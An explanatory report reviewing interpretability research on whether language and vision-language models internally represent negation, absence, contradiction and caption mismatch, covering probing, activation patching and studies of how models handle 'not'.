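# Whether AI models represent absence, contradiction and mismatch internally

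## What it would mean for a model to represent an absence or a mismatch

Language models and vision-language models are neural networks, which are programs that turn text or images into long lists of numbers and compute an answer from them. The field of interpretability tries to establish what those numbers represent. Most of its work concerns things that are in the input, such as a dog in a photograph or the subject of a sentence. This report covers other cases: a sentence that rules something out, an object that is not in the picture, two statements that cannot both be true, and a caption that does not fit its image. People rely on such information all the time. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?* that in a diagnosis, a missing symptom may matter more than dozens of bodily processes that work as they should. The question is whether anything inside a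 model represents the absence or conflict itself, or whether the model reaches its answers without such a representation.

The example used throughout is a photograph of a dog on grass, with no cat in it, and three sentences: "a dog and no cat", "a cat and no dog", and "there is a cat".

### Negation, absence, contradiction and mismatch

Negation is an operation in language. The word "no" in "a dog and no cat" excludes the cat whether or not a picture exists. Absence is a fact about an input, so a photograph can lack a cat even if nobody has written a caption for it. The same photograph also lacks a piano, a lighthouse and countless other things, so an absence is worth representing only when somebody names the missing thing, expects it, or needs to know about it.

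Two claims contradict each other when they cannot both be true. "A dog and no cat" contradicts "there is a cat" if both describe the same picture, and a reader can tell this without seeing the picture. A mismatch is a disagreement between a claim and the evidence for it. "There is a cat" is consistent on its own, but it does not match a photograph with no cat in it.

The four notions need not occur together. "A dog and no cat" fits the photograph but contains a negation, so a unit that fired on the word "no" would wrongly flag it as a mismatch. The same unit would miss "there is a cat", which does not fit the photograph but contains no negation. "A cat and no dog" is wrong about both animals but has exactly the same words as the correct caption, so a model that treats a caption as an unordered set of words could not tell the two apart.

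### A missing signal and a signal that something is missing

Suppose a network has a unit that becomes active when the network detects a cat. The unit stays at zero on a photograph of a dog, but it would also stay at zero on a blank image, or on a photograph where the network overlooked a cat behind the dog. The zero means only that the network has not represented a cat. To represent that there is no cat, the network needs something whose value increases because the cat is absent.

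Hesse and colleagues give this a definition. Let $C$ be 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it does not, and hold everything else in the image $x$ fixed. A unit $z$ encodes the absence of the concept when

$$z(x, C=1) < z(x, C=0).$$

Such a unit needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and a source of positive input that the concept can cancel. With a weight of −1 from the cat unit and a constant input of 1, the new unit outputs 1 for the dog photograph and 0 if the photograph also contains a cat. The positive input can also come from another concept's unit, such as a dog unit, which makes the new unit active for "dog and not cat". Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel, and it learned weights of this form. Its output for "no green pixel" took positive input from the red and blue pixels and negative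 input from the green one.

Ordinary image classifiers contain such units too. The same researchers took the 100 images that most excited each channel in the last layer of VGG19, an older classifier, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. The average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it suppressed the channel. Many networks pass their units through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. After that step, a suppressed unit looks the same as one that nothing excited, so researchers have to measure activations before the ReLU to tell them apart.

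However, the definition is broad enough to include a channel for Border Collies that another breed's features suppress, and that channel is still mostly about Border Collies. A general signal that the thing in question is absent would have to work for cats, pianos and anything else someone might ask about.

A reliable cat detector at zero carries the same information as an absence unit at one, but only the absence unit can push an answer towards "no", because a zero adds nothing to a weighted sum. A network without an absence signal can still answer correctly if "no" is its default and only an active cat unit overrides it. However, such a network has no internal state that distinguishes checking for a cat and finding none from never checking, so a monitor would have nothing to detect.

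### Where such a signal could sit

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at a given layer and token position are its activations. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out normalisation steps, layer $\ell$ computes

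$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Nothing overwrites the stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, and researchers can ask what each part contributed.

An attention head computes, for each position, how much weight to give every position it can draw on, then copies in information from them according to those weights. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream at that position, passes it through a nonlinear function and writes the result back. In "a dog and no cat", the words "no" and "cat" start out at different positions, so only attention can combine their information.

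A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for directions, which are fixed patterns across many neurons whose strength follows one concept. This works often enough to be useful, but Barez and colleagues list enough counterexamples that nobody should assume it works for absence or mismatch.

Models that handle images come in two kinds, and the difference matters a great deal here. A dual-encoder model has one network for images and another for text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector, and the model scores the pair by cosine similarity,

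$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

where $u$ is the image vector and $v$ the text vector. As Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, describe the set-up, the two encoders work independently. So the image encoder has to produce its vector before anyone has named a cat, and neither encoder ever has both the photograph and the sentence "there is a cat" to compare. In a dual-encoder model the mismatch exists only as a low score, and a low score does not identify the part of the caption that is wrong.

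A generative vision-language model is a language model that takes image tokens along with text and generates an answer. The image and the question pass through the same layers, so attention can carry information from the part of the image with the dog to the word "cat" in the question. Some middle layer could in principle compute that the question asks about something missing from the image, and write that to the residual stream as a separate signal.

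### Tools for reading and changing activations

The simplest instrument is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the model's activations. To train one, the researcher collects activations from many inputs and labels each input (cat, no cat). Training adjusts only the probe, and the model stays frozen.

The last step of a language model multiplies the final residual vector by a matrix to give every word in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. The logit lens applies that step to a vector from an earlier layer to show which words the layer is promoting. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the lens to examine how a model interprets a phrase like "not gas". The lens works well for content that corresponds to a word, but a mismatch signal might not correspond to any word, and then the lens would show noise.

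Activation patching changes an activation inside the model to test whether it affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, for example the dog photograph and the same photograph with a cat added, each with the question "Is there a cat?". The researcher then replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from the other. The usual score is the fraction of the difference between the two runs that the patch recovers. A cruder variant, ablation, replaces the activation with zero or an average.

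Sparse autoencoders look for directions without using labels. They are small networks that learn to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i f_i$, with most of the coefficients $\alpha_i$ at zero. Researchers then name each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the entries never or almost never become active, according to Barez and colleagues, and many of the rest may not affect the model's output. The naming step can also miss absences. The inputs that most activate a "no cat" entry are inputs without cats, and a person who sees pictures of dogs and lawns will probably name the entry "dogs on lawns". Hesse and colleagues found this problem with the standard methods for image models, and they propose also looking at the inputs that lower a unit's activation the most.

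### Four grades of evidence

Philosophers' criteria for what counts as a representation apply well to AI models. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish internal states that merely carry information, states that hold it in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that a representation carry information, that the system use that information, and that the representation can be wrong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, adds that the behaviour in question should survive small changes in conditions. In experiments, these criteria amount to four grades of evidence: the output is right; a probe can read the property from the model's internal states; the probe still works for new wordings, objects and tasks; and changing the signal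 changes the output.

A correct output is the weakest of these as evidence, because a model that answers "no" when asked about a cat in the dog photograph may answer "no" by default. A wrong output is also poor evidence that the model lacks the representation. Zhou and colleagues gave language models pairs of prompts that differed only by a negation, and measured which of two candidate answers the models preferred. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly on 95.2 per cent of the positive prompts but only 50.5 per cent of the negated ones, with errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet adding the negation shifted its preference in the right direction in 97.4 per cent of the pairs, so something in the model was responding to negation even where the answer was wrong.

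A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract the information from the model, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that takes three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and has three internal units holding $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights on these units are 0, 1 and 0, so the first unit has no effect on the output, even though a probe reads $i+j$ from it perfectly.

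A probe can also score well by computing the property itself, even if the model doesn't represent it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews the standard check, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it scores nearly as well on those, it is memorising. Another check is to probe a model that ought to lack the property, which gives a baseline for interpreting the score. Koishigarina and colleagues trained CLIP-style encoders only to register which colours were present in a two-object scene, with no incentive to link a colour to an object. Linear probes for the colour of a particular object still scored 0.66 on the image vectors and 0.85 on the text vectors, against 0.96 on the image vectors of the real CLIP. Random guessing among eight colours would score 0.12, but guessing between the two colours in the scene would score about 0.5.

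A reading meets the third grade if it survives a change of wording, object or task. This matters because two properties often coincide in a probe's training data, which then can't show which one the probe has picked up. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained on ally trials and tested on rival trials ranked the true bit almost perfectly backwards, scoring 0.006 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, though it also had about twice as many examples.

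Comparing a probe with a classifier that only counts words is a simple way to check whether the probe detects more than vocabulary. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports probes that predict which capability a request to a language model calls for. On the main test, the probes on Llama-3.1-8B scored 94.0 per cent, but a word-counting classifier already reached 83.3 per cent. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the scores were 60.5 and 38.6 per cent. The probes had found more than vocabulary, but they lost about a third of their accuracy when the wording was misleading. Even a probe that passes every such test may be reading an activation that the model never uses.

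Causal evidence closes that gap. If a "no cat" signal is real, removing it on the dog photograph should move the answer towards "yes", and adding it to a photograph with a cat should move the answer towards "no". Neither change should affect the answer to "Is there a dog?". This last requirement, specificity, is the easiest to skip. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why an effect reliably different from zero is not enough, since other structure that happens to correlate with the signal can produce one. The right comparison is with a scrambled control put through the same procedure. Even a clean result doesn't show whether other routes through the model do the same job, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends treating a discovered circuit only as a way to intervene on the model until someone has ruled out the alternatives.

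Evidence that meets a higher grade does not always meet the lower ones. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could read the count from some tokens in the final layer, although patching those tokens no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, patching object tokens flipped the prediction, but probes recovered little from them. An activation can therefore affect the output even when probes can read little from it, and it is then unclear what information the activation carried.

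Harding's requirement that a representation can be wrong suggests the most convincing experiment. The image would show a cat half hidden behind the dog, so that the model misses the cat and answers "no". If the "no cat" signal is active there, and correcting it changes the answer to "yes", then the signal explains the model's mistake as well as its correct answers.

### A detector for "not" is not enough

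In 2015 and 2016, researchers inspecting recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers, were already finding single neurons that tracked negation. But such a neuron may only track the word "not" or "no", and this confound runs through nearly all the work on negation. As Zhou and colleagues observe, "not" can attach to any concept, so on its own it contributes nothing towards the answer, and the model has to combine it with whatever it negates. A detector for "no" gives the same reading for "a dog and no cat" and "a cat and no dog".

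Carefully chosen sentences can separate the candidates. Each column below is one candidate, which a probe might detect while its designer believes it has detected another.

| Sentence | Contains "no" | Rules out a cat | Fits the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog and no cat | yes | yes | yes |
| a cat and no dog | yes | no | no |
| there is a cat | no | no | no |
| a dog alone on the grass | no | yes | yes |
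| a dog | no | no | yes |
| no dog and no cat | yes | yes | no |

The first four rows are enough to show whether a signal only detects the word "no". The last two rows are needed to distinguish a signal that the sentence excludes a cat from a signal that the sentence fits the picture, because the columns for those two signals agree in the first four rows.

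## How language models process the word "not"

A language model that reads "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should continue with a word like "dog" rather than "frog". To choose correctly, it has to combine "not" with "amphibian". Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could combine them in sentences of the form "X that is not Y is", where X is a broad class such as animals and Y is the excluded property.

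Under the suppression hypothesis, the model first promotes words related to "animal", such as "dog", "horse" and "frog", and then suppresses the amphibians, so it outputs "dog" rather than "frog". Under the construction hypothesis, the model first builds a vector for "not amphibian", which combines with "animal" to promote "dog" and "horse" directly.

Only construction gives the model an internal state that represents the negated content and becomes stronger because the sentence rules amphibians out. If the model used suppression alone, a researcher would find only a lower score for "frog". Earlier studies of attention heads pointed towards suppression because they found heads that lower the score of whichever word they attend to.

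### Early models that ignored "not"

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added "not" to sentences with a missing word and compared the words that models filled in with and without it. BERT-large, a model trained to fill in hidden words, completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". On the two largest sets of facts, its first choice was the same with and without the negation in 45 and 54 per cent of cases. They also trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It memorised the sentences but did badly on new ones, with a precision of 0.2. When they fine-tuned it to classify sentences as true or false, it reached 100 per cent accuracy, which shows that the network could learn negation but had not learned it from filling gaps.

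A model can also handle negated questions well by using a shortcut learned from its training data. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports that all but one of its models gave their original answer to a negated question 48 to 94 per cent of the time. The exception, a model trained on a large set of reading-comprehension questions called SQuAD, did so less than 3 per cent of the time. However, 85 per cent of the SQuAD training questions with "n't" and 89 per cent of those with "never" had no answer, so the model could have learned to reply that there was no answer whenever it saw either term.

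Researchers later looked inside GPT-2 Small, an early generative model. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and measured how the negation changed the probability of a target word $t$:

$$\mathrm{NES} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated}).$$

They then copied activations from the affirmative run into the negated one, which changed the score most in layers 4 to 6, especially in two attention heads. The location is plausible, but the score is hard to interpret because Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive value as a failure. Suppose the target is "Paris" and the prompts are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not". A model that understands the negation should give "Paris" a lower probability after "not", which makes the score positive. So the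 100 per cent failure rate they report for sentences about capitals might reflect correct behaviour. On sentence pairs from an outside benchmark, disabling the same heads moved the score in the opposite direction, and only from 0.762 to 0.755. The study suggests where negation affects GPT-2 but does not show what the heads do with it.

### Models that respond to "not" and still answer wrongly

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 factual questions by hand, used GPT-4 to double the number, and put each question into four templates, such as "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:". This gave 648 pairs. Each pair has an affirmative prompt $P_+$ with a correct answer $y_+$ ("frog") and a negated prompt $P_-$ with a correct answer $y_-$ ("dog"). If $\ell_P(t)$ is the logit of word $t$ after prompt $P$, the model's preference for $a$ over $b$ is

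$$\Delta(P; a, b) = \ell_P(a) - \ell_P(b).$$

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the right answer, and the researchers compute it separately for each kind of prompt:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_+ = \Pr[\Delta(P_+; y_+, y_-) > 0], \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_- = \Pr[\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > 0].$$

Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the negation moves the preference in the right direction:

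$$\mathrm{Sens} = \Pr[\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > \Delta(P_+; y_-, y_+)].$$

Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 6 logits after the affirmative prompt and by 1 after the negated one. The model chooses "frog" both times, so it gets the negated prompt wrong. But the negation moves the preference 5 logits towards "dog", so the pair still counts as sensitive.

All six models tested, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, showed this combination. The last column gives accuracy on negated prompts after the researchers disabled attention in the later layers. All figures are percentages.

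| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Sensitivity is a lenient measure, since a shift of a hundredth of a logit counts as much as a shift of five. But the shifts do not seem to be an accident of the chosen words. When the researchers replaced the two answers with random words, 500 times per model, the average shift was almost never as large. The results were similar when they repeated the test with several correct answers for each prompt.

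Zhou and colleagues think the accuracy near 50 per cent reflects a bias towards the affirmative answer rather than guessing. Across versions of OLMo-2 saved during training, accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply at first and later partly recovered. A habit of answering "frog" whenever "amphibian" appears would produce such a fall, but it is not obvious that simply failing to understand negation would.

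To find the source of the bias, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention heads by letting the final token attend only to itself and the first token, which holds no useful information. This intervention is fairly mild because in Llama these two tokens already receive 79.5 per cent of the final token's attention. Disabling every head from layer 17 of 32 onwards raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent, while its accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to normal. So the late heads, which Zhou and colleagues call shortcut heads, were promoting "frog" in response to "amphibian" alone.

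The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the best layer was chosen on the same prompts used to report the result. Even with the shortcut heads turned off, Llama still gets a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the shortcut cannot explain all of the errors.

### One sentence, layer by layer

The evidence is enough to trace how Llama-3.1-8B processes the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" through the network, although the layer numbers come from the whole set of prompts rather than from this one.

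In the first few layers, attention copies information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". Zhou and colleagues took the residual stream at the last token of Y, reduced it to two dimensions and looked for a direction that separates negated prompts from affirmative ones. By layer 4, the separation was almost perfect on held-out prompts. This only shows that the information has reached that token. The affirmative example in their dataset has "indeed" in place of "not", so a classifier that merely detected which of the two words was in the prompt would score just as well.

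Around layer 14, attention heads at the final "a" collect information from the earlier words. Disabling attention in a small window of layers there sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Replacing the output of these heads with their output from the affirmative prompt also pointed to the middle layers. This is the study's best causal evidence about how the model gets negation right.

Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to attention outputs from layers 10 to 18 to find out what the heads write into the residual stream. The heads promoted "solid" when the prompt contained "not gas", "America" when it contained "not in Asia", and "inland" when it contained "not located near the ocean". For the amphibian sentence, the expected word is "mammal".

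A few layers later, around layer 17, the shortcut heads act on the same position and promote "frog". Between roughly layers 17 and 25, MLPs turn the constructed concept into specific answers such as "dog". The evidence for this last step is the weakest. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found entries consistent with it, such as one that promoted "Windows" and ".exe" after a request for operating systems that are not open source. They found such entries for only 8 of the roughly 20 prompts they inspected. For the rest, they could not interpret the entries, or the effect lay in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

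At the end, the model adds up the contributions of its components. Whether it answers "dog" or "frog" depends on whether the heads around layer 14 and the MLPs after them outweigh the shortcut.

### How strong the evidence for construction is

Zhou and colleagues used a language model to annotate the words that the model being studied promoted or suppressed most. For more than 80 per cent of the negated prompts, the annotator found a word related to "not Y" among the ten most promoted words in at least one layer. For more than 30 per cent, it found a word related to Y among the most suppressed. Both counts peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model both constructs a representation of "not Y" and suppresses Y, and that construction plays the larger part.

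The examples are persuasive, but the percentages are weaker evidence. With ten words in each of nine layers, the annotator had ninety chances per prompt to find a suitable word. It would help to know how often the annotator finds a suitable word in lists from a different prompt. The comparison between 80 and 30 per cent is also uneven, because the words at the bottom of a logit-lens list are often uninterpretable even when those at the top make sense.

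Researchers can also miss suppression if a head promotes "frog" after the affirmative prompt but stops doing so after the negated one. The head's output on the negated prompt then contains nothing about frogs, so "frog" will not appear among the suppressed words. Researchers can detect the change only by comparing the two runs.

The model seems to replace the negated phrase with a typical alternative, which is not quite the same as representing exclusion. "Solid" is a reasonable replacement for "not gas", but a liquid is not a gas either, and "America" covers only part of "not in Asia". The internal representation of "solid" might also look much the same whether it came from "not gas" or from the word "solid", which would make it hard for a probe to tell whether the sentence had excluded anything.

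A concept can remain detectable in a model's activations even when the prompt excludes it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B to avoid a concept and trained probes to detect it in the activations. They kept only the cases in which the model obeyed. Averaged over all token positions, the probes detected the concept nearly as well as when the prompt mentioned it without prohibiting it, and far better than when the prompt left it out. At the last token alone, the difference peaked in the early layers and then faded. Ramnauth and Scassellati point out that an instruction to avoid something is different from a statement that it is absent. Still, a probe for cats will probably respond to "a dog and no cat".

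### A negation signal shared across questions

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions with one answer, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", then repeated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" inserted. Their benchmark has 105,048 pairs, drawn from six existing sets of factual, logical and visual questions. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing between two words.

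When models had answered a question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated version in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Llama 3.1-8B did worst, at 71 per cent, and Gemma 3-27B did best. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated their answers in 52 per cent and about 40 per cent of cases. When models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the same kind, such as another city.

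Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of the negation in the successful cases through four open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B. The effect went mostly from the negation word to the words that define the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, and from there to the final token, where the answer forms, in layers 22 to 25. Little of it went directly to the final token. The route resembles the one in Llama, where "not" first reaches "amphibian" and then the end of the sentence.

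Negation shifted the residual stream at the final token in nearly the same direction whatever the question was about. The average cosine similarity between an individual shift and the mean shift reached 0.853 at layer 22. Because the shift is so similar for capitals, colours and people's names, it can hardly contain the new answer. It seems to mark the question as negated and leave later layers to find an alternative. Yoon and colleagues call this shift the negation signal.

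Similarity alone would be weak evidence, since any extra word might also shift the activations in a consistent way. So they subtracted the mean shift from the final token's activations in negated prompts. In Gemma 3-12B, this restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases, and the later attention and MLP outputs moved back towards their values for the original question. The effect was much weaker in other models. At the layers chosen for comparison, subtracting the shift raised the rate of original answers from 1.1 to 11.6 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B and made practically no difference in Llama 3.1-8B (19.6 and 19.7 per cent). In Llama, the subtraction worked best at layer 13, close to where Zhou and colleagues found their mid-layer heads.

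Translation gives cleaner causal evidence, and Llama does show the effect there. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference in activations across 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in a negation, then added or subtracted that average while the model translated other sentences. For English sentences in Llama 3.1-8B, adding it produced a negated translation in 94.9 per cent of cases, and subtracting it removed the negation in 91.0 per cent. These rates count only fluent translations in the right language whose other content stayed the same. Random directions typically had no effect.

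A direction computed from English also worked for French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences, so it cannot be tied to the English word "not". In 44 cases the models translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word like "unwilling" instead of an explicit negation, and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68.2 per cent of these cases. A single sparse-autoencoder entry gave similar control in each of the three models with suitable autoencoders.

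By the standard of causal evidence, this is a real signal of polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. But Nguyen and colleagues mostly used sentences with one clause and applied the change to every word. In longer sentences, they picked out the main clause themselves. Their experiments therefore cannot show how a model links a negation to the right part of a sentence, which it must do to tell "a dog and no cat" from "a cat and no dog". A translator can also pass a negation along without working out what it leaves possible. Polarity directions also turn up in other models. For example, *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports one in CLIP's text encoder. Polarity is easy to confuse with truth, but a negated statement can be true or false, so negation is an important test for truth probes.

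### How the signal produces a new answer

Downstream of the signal, Yoon and colleagues found three kinds of components in Gemma 3-12B:

- Some attention heads look up the original answer, and they do so less under negation. In successful cases, one head in layer 31 reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent.
- Other heads pay more attention to words like "the capital of". They support cities in general rather than any particular city.
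- Certain MLP neurons favour particular candidates within the category, such as "Paris".

When the researchers reset five of the heads and 256 of the neurons to the values they have without negation, the model returned to its original answer in 56.3 per cent of cases. Resetting randomly chosen components had far less effect on its preference. The labels are slightly oversimplified, however, because the neurons said to promote alternatives helped the alternative mostly by suppressing the original answer. When the researchers doubled the change in these neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the alternative fell by 1.06.

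Models tend to favour the same replies to negated questions whatever the original answer was. If a model's stock reply to negated questions about capitals is "Paris", it will do well when asked what is not the capital of Spain and badly when asked what is not the capital of France. A model that represented "anything but this answer" would not have this weakness. Yoon and colleagues found this weakness in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, where models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also their most common reply under negation.

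### Why confident answers survive

Models also repeated an answer, such as "Madrid" for the capital of Spain, more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the correction being too weak. When the model repeated the answer, the same head in layer 31 still reduced its attention to words like "Spain", but only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent. The researchers strengthened the correction by removing the heads' contributions from those words and doubling the change in the neurons. This lowered the repetition rate to 57.6 per cent in a set of cases where Gemma had always repeated itself.

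Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found a similar pattern with direct instructions. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. If $P_0$ is the probability of the word without the instruction, the chance that the model used it anyway was about

$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This gives 5 per cent for a word that the model would hardly have used and 45 per cent for one that it was certain to use. The curve fits averages well and individual prompts poorly. Among prompts with a high $P_0$, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.90 when the model obeyed and by only 0.19 when it did not. Some of that gap is inevitable, because a failure by definition requires the word to stay likely.

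A rival explanation is that naming a word primes the model to produce it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) reports that a few middle-layer heads amplify forbidden words. Rana also found some priming, with the instruction making the word more likely in 27 per cent of failures. But in most failures, the model suppressed the word too weakly in its final layers. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures and 93 per cent of successes, so this pattern did not signal failure.

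A correction that is too weak explains many failures, but it is less clear why confident answers are harder to correct. Yoon and colleagues found that the lookup heads' support for the answer was not greater in failures in any of their four models, and was clearly lower in the smallest. Stronger support from these heads therefore does not seem to explain why confident answers survive, and the source of their extra support remains unknown.

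Their training method nevertheless builds on the link with confidence. It takes the shift that the negation already causes in the model's logits and enlarges it:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{logit}} = \mathrm{logit}(x) + \beta\,[\mathrm{logit}(x^{\mathrm{neg}}) - \mathrm{logit}(x)], \qquad \beta \geq 1,$$

where $x$ is the original question and $x^{\mathrm{neg}}$ the negated one. The factor $\beta$ is the smallest that puts some other word ahead of the original answer by a set margin, and the margin is larger for answers in which the model was more confident. The model then learns to reproduce these enlarged shifts, with a penalty for changing its replies to ordinary questions.

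Gemma 3-12B went from changing its answers under negation 58.1 per cent of the time to 96.6 per cent on the kind of questions used in training, and from 46.9 to 85.0 per cent on the other five benchmarks. Its general ability barely changed. Simpler methods had side effects. Preference training, which rewards an alternative over the original answer, changed every answer, but only 43 per cent of the new ones were of the right kind. Training on sample answers made the model repeat a few stock replies.

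The method only magnifies the model's own response to "not", so its success suggests that this response already pointed to sensible alternatives but was too small. It does not show whether the trained model has learned to exclude the original answer or just moves away from it more readily.

### How far the two accounts conflict

Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to shortcut heads that work against a sound negation mechanism. Yoon and colleagues think the mechanism itself is at fault, because it suppresses the original answer without using it to decide what to exclude. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the different prompts they used. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the excluded property is in the prompt, so the model can construct an answer such as "mammal" by combining "not" with "amphibian". In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the excluded answer, Madrid,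 does not appear, so the model has to look it up before it can exclude it. Suppressing that lookup is an easy way to avoid saying "Madrid".

The two teams' measurements are suited to detecting different effects. Zhou and colleagues examined the output of attention heads on negated prompts, which reveals new content such as "solid". Yoon and colleagues compared negated and original runs, which reveals lookups that became weaker. Zhou's team also used base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and scored a choice between two words, while Yoon's team used instruction-tuned models and scored free-form answers.

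The shortcut heads and the lookup heads may be the same heads. A head that promotes "frog" because of "amphibian" is looking up a typical amphibian, and this lookup becomes a shortcut when negation fails to weaken it. One test would be to check whether Llama's late heads attend less to "amphibian" on the negated prompts that the model gets right.

One disagreement would remain after such a merger. If competing heads cause most failures, removing their contributions should fix many of those failures. Zhou and colleagues gained 17 percentage points in Llama by disabling all attention from layer 17 on. Yoon and colleagues removed only the contributions of five lookup heads in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and the model still repeated its answer in 97.2 per cent of the cases it had been getting wrong. Doubling the change in the neurons reduced this to 63.7 per cent. The shortcut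 could be spread over many more than five heads, or it could matter less for questions that require a lookup. Running both interventions on both sets of prompts would distinguish between these explanations.

Yoon and colleagues also contrast models with people, who, they say, first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. They acknowledge more recent work in which these steps overlap in people and depend on context, so the contrast may be less sharp.

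### Whether "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a fair test

Hardly anyone asks a question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" in earnest. Anything except Madrid is a correct answer. A person who received the question in a message might assume a typing error and reply "Madrid", which would be helpful but would count as a failure in the benchmark. Yoon and colleagues had a language model screen their questions for grammar, ambiguity and the scope of the negation, but told it to ignore whether a question sounded natural. Some of the repeated answers could therefore reflect a reasonable guess about what the user meant. That guess would be most likely where the original question is familiar and the model is confident, so it could explain part of the link between confidence and repetition.

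Linguists distinguish between what a negation means and what people use it for. Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) point out in *Context Matters* that tests of language models have almost always covered only the meaning. Earlier, when Kassner and Schütze gave BERT "The capital of X is not", it suggested words like "listed" and "known". They accepted these as appropriate because people write such sentences more often than they write that some capital is not Paris. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested BERT on sentences such as "A robin is not a" and added 16 sentences with more natural negations for the same reason.

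However, odd wording cannot explain all the failures. Zhou and colleagues' prompts are ordinary requests, such as a list of animals that are not amphibians, and the models still preferred the wrong answer about half the time. Rana's instruction not to use a certain word leaves little doubt about what the user wants. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2024) uses sentences in which the context rules a particular word in or out, depending only on whether a verb is negated. The larger version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, responded roughly as it should, but every model tested still ranked the ruled-out word first in a significant number of cases.

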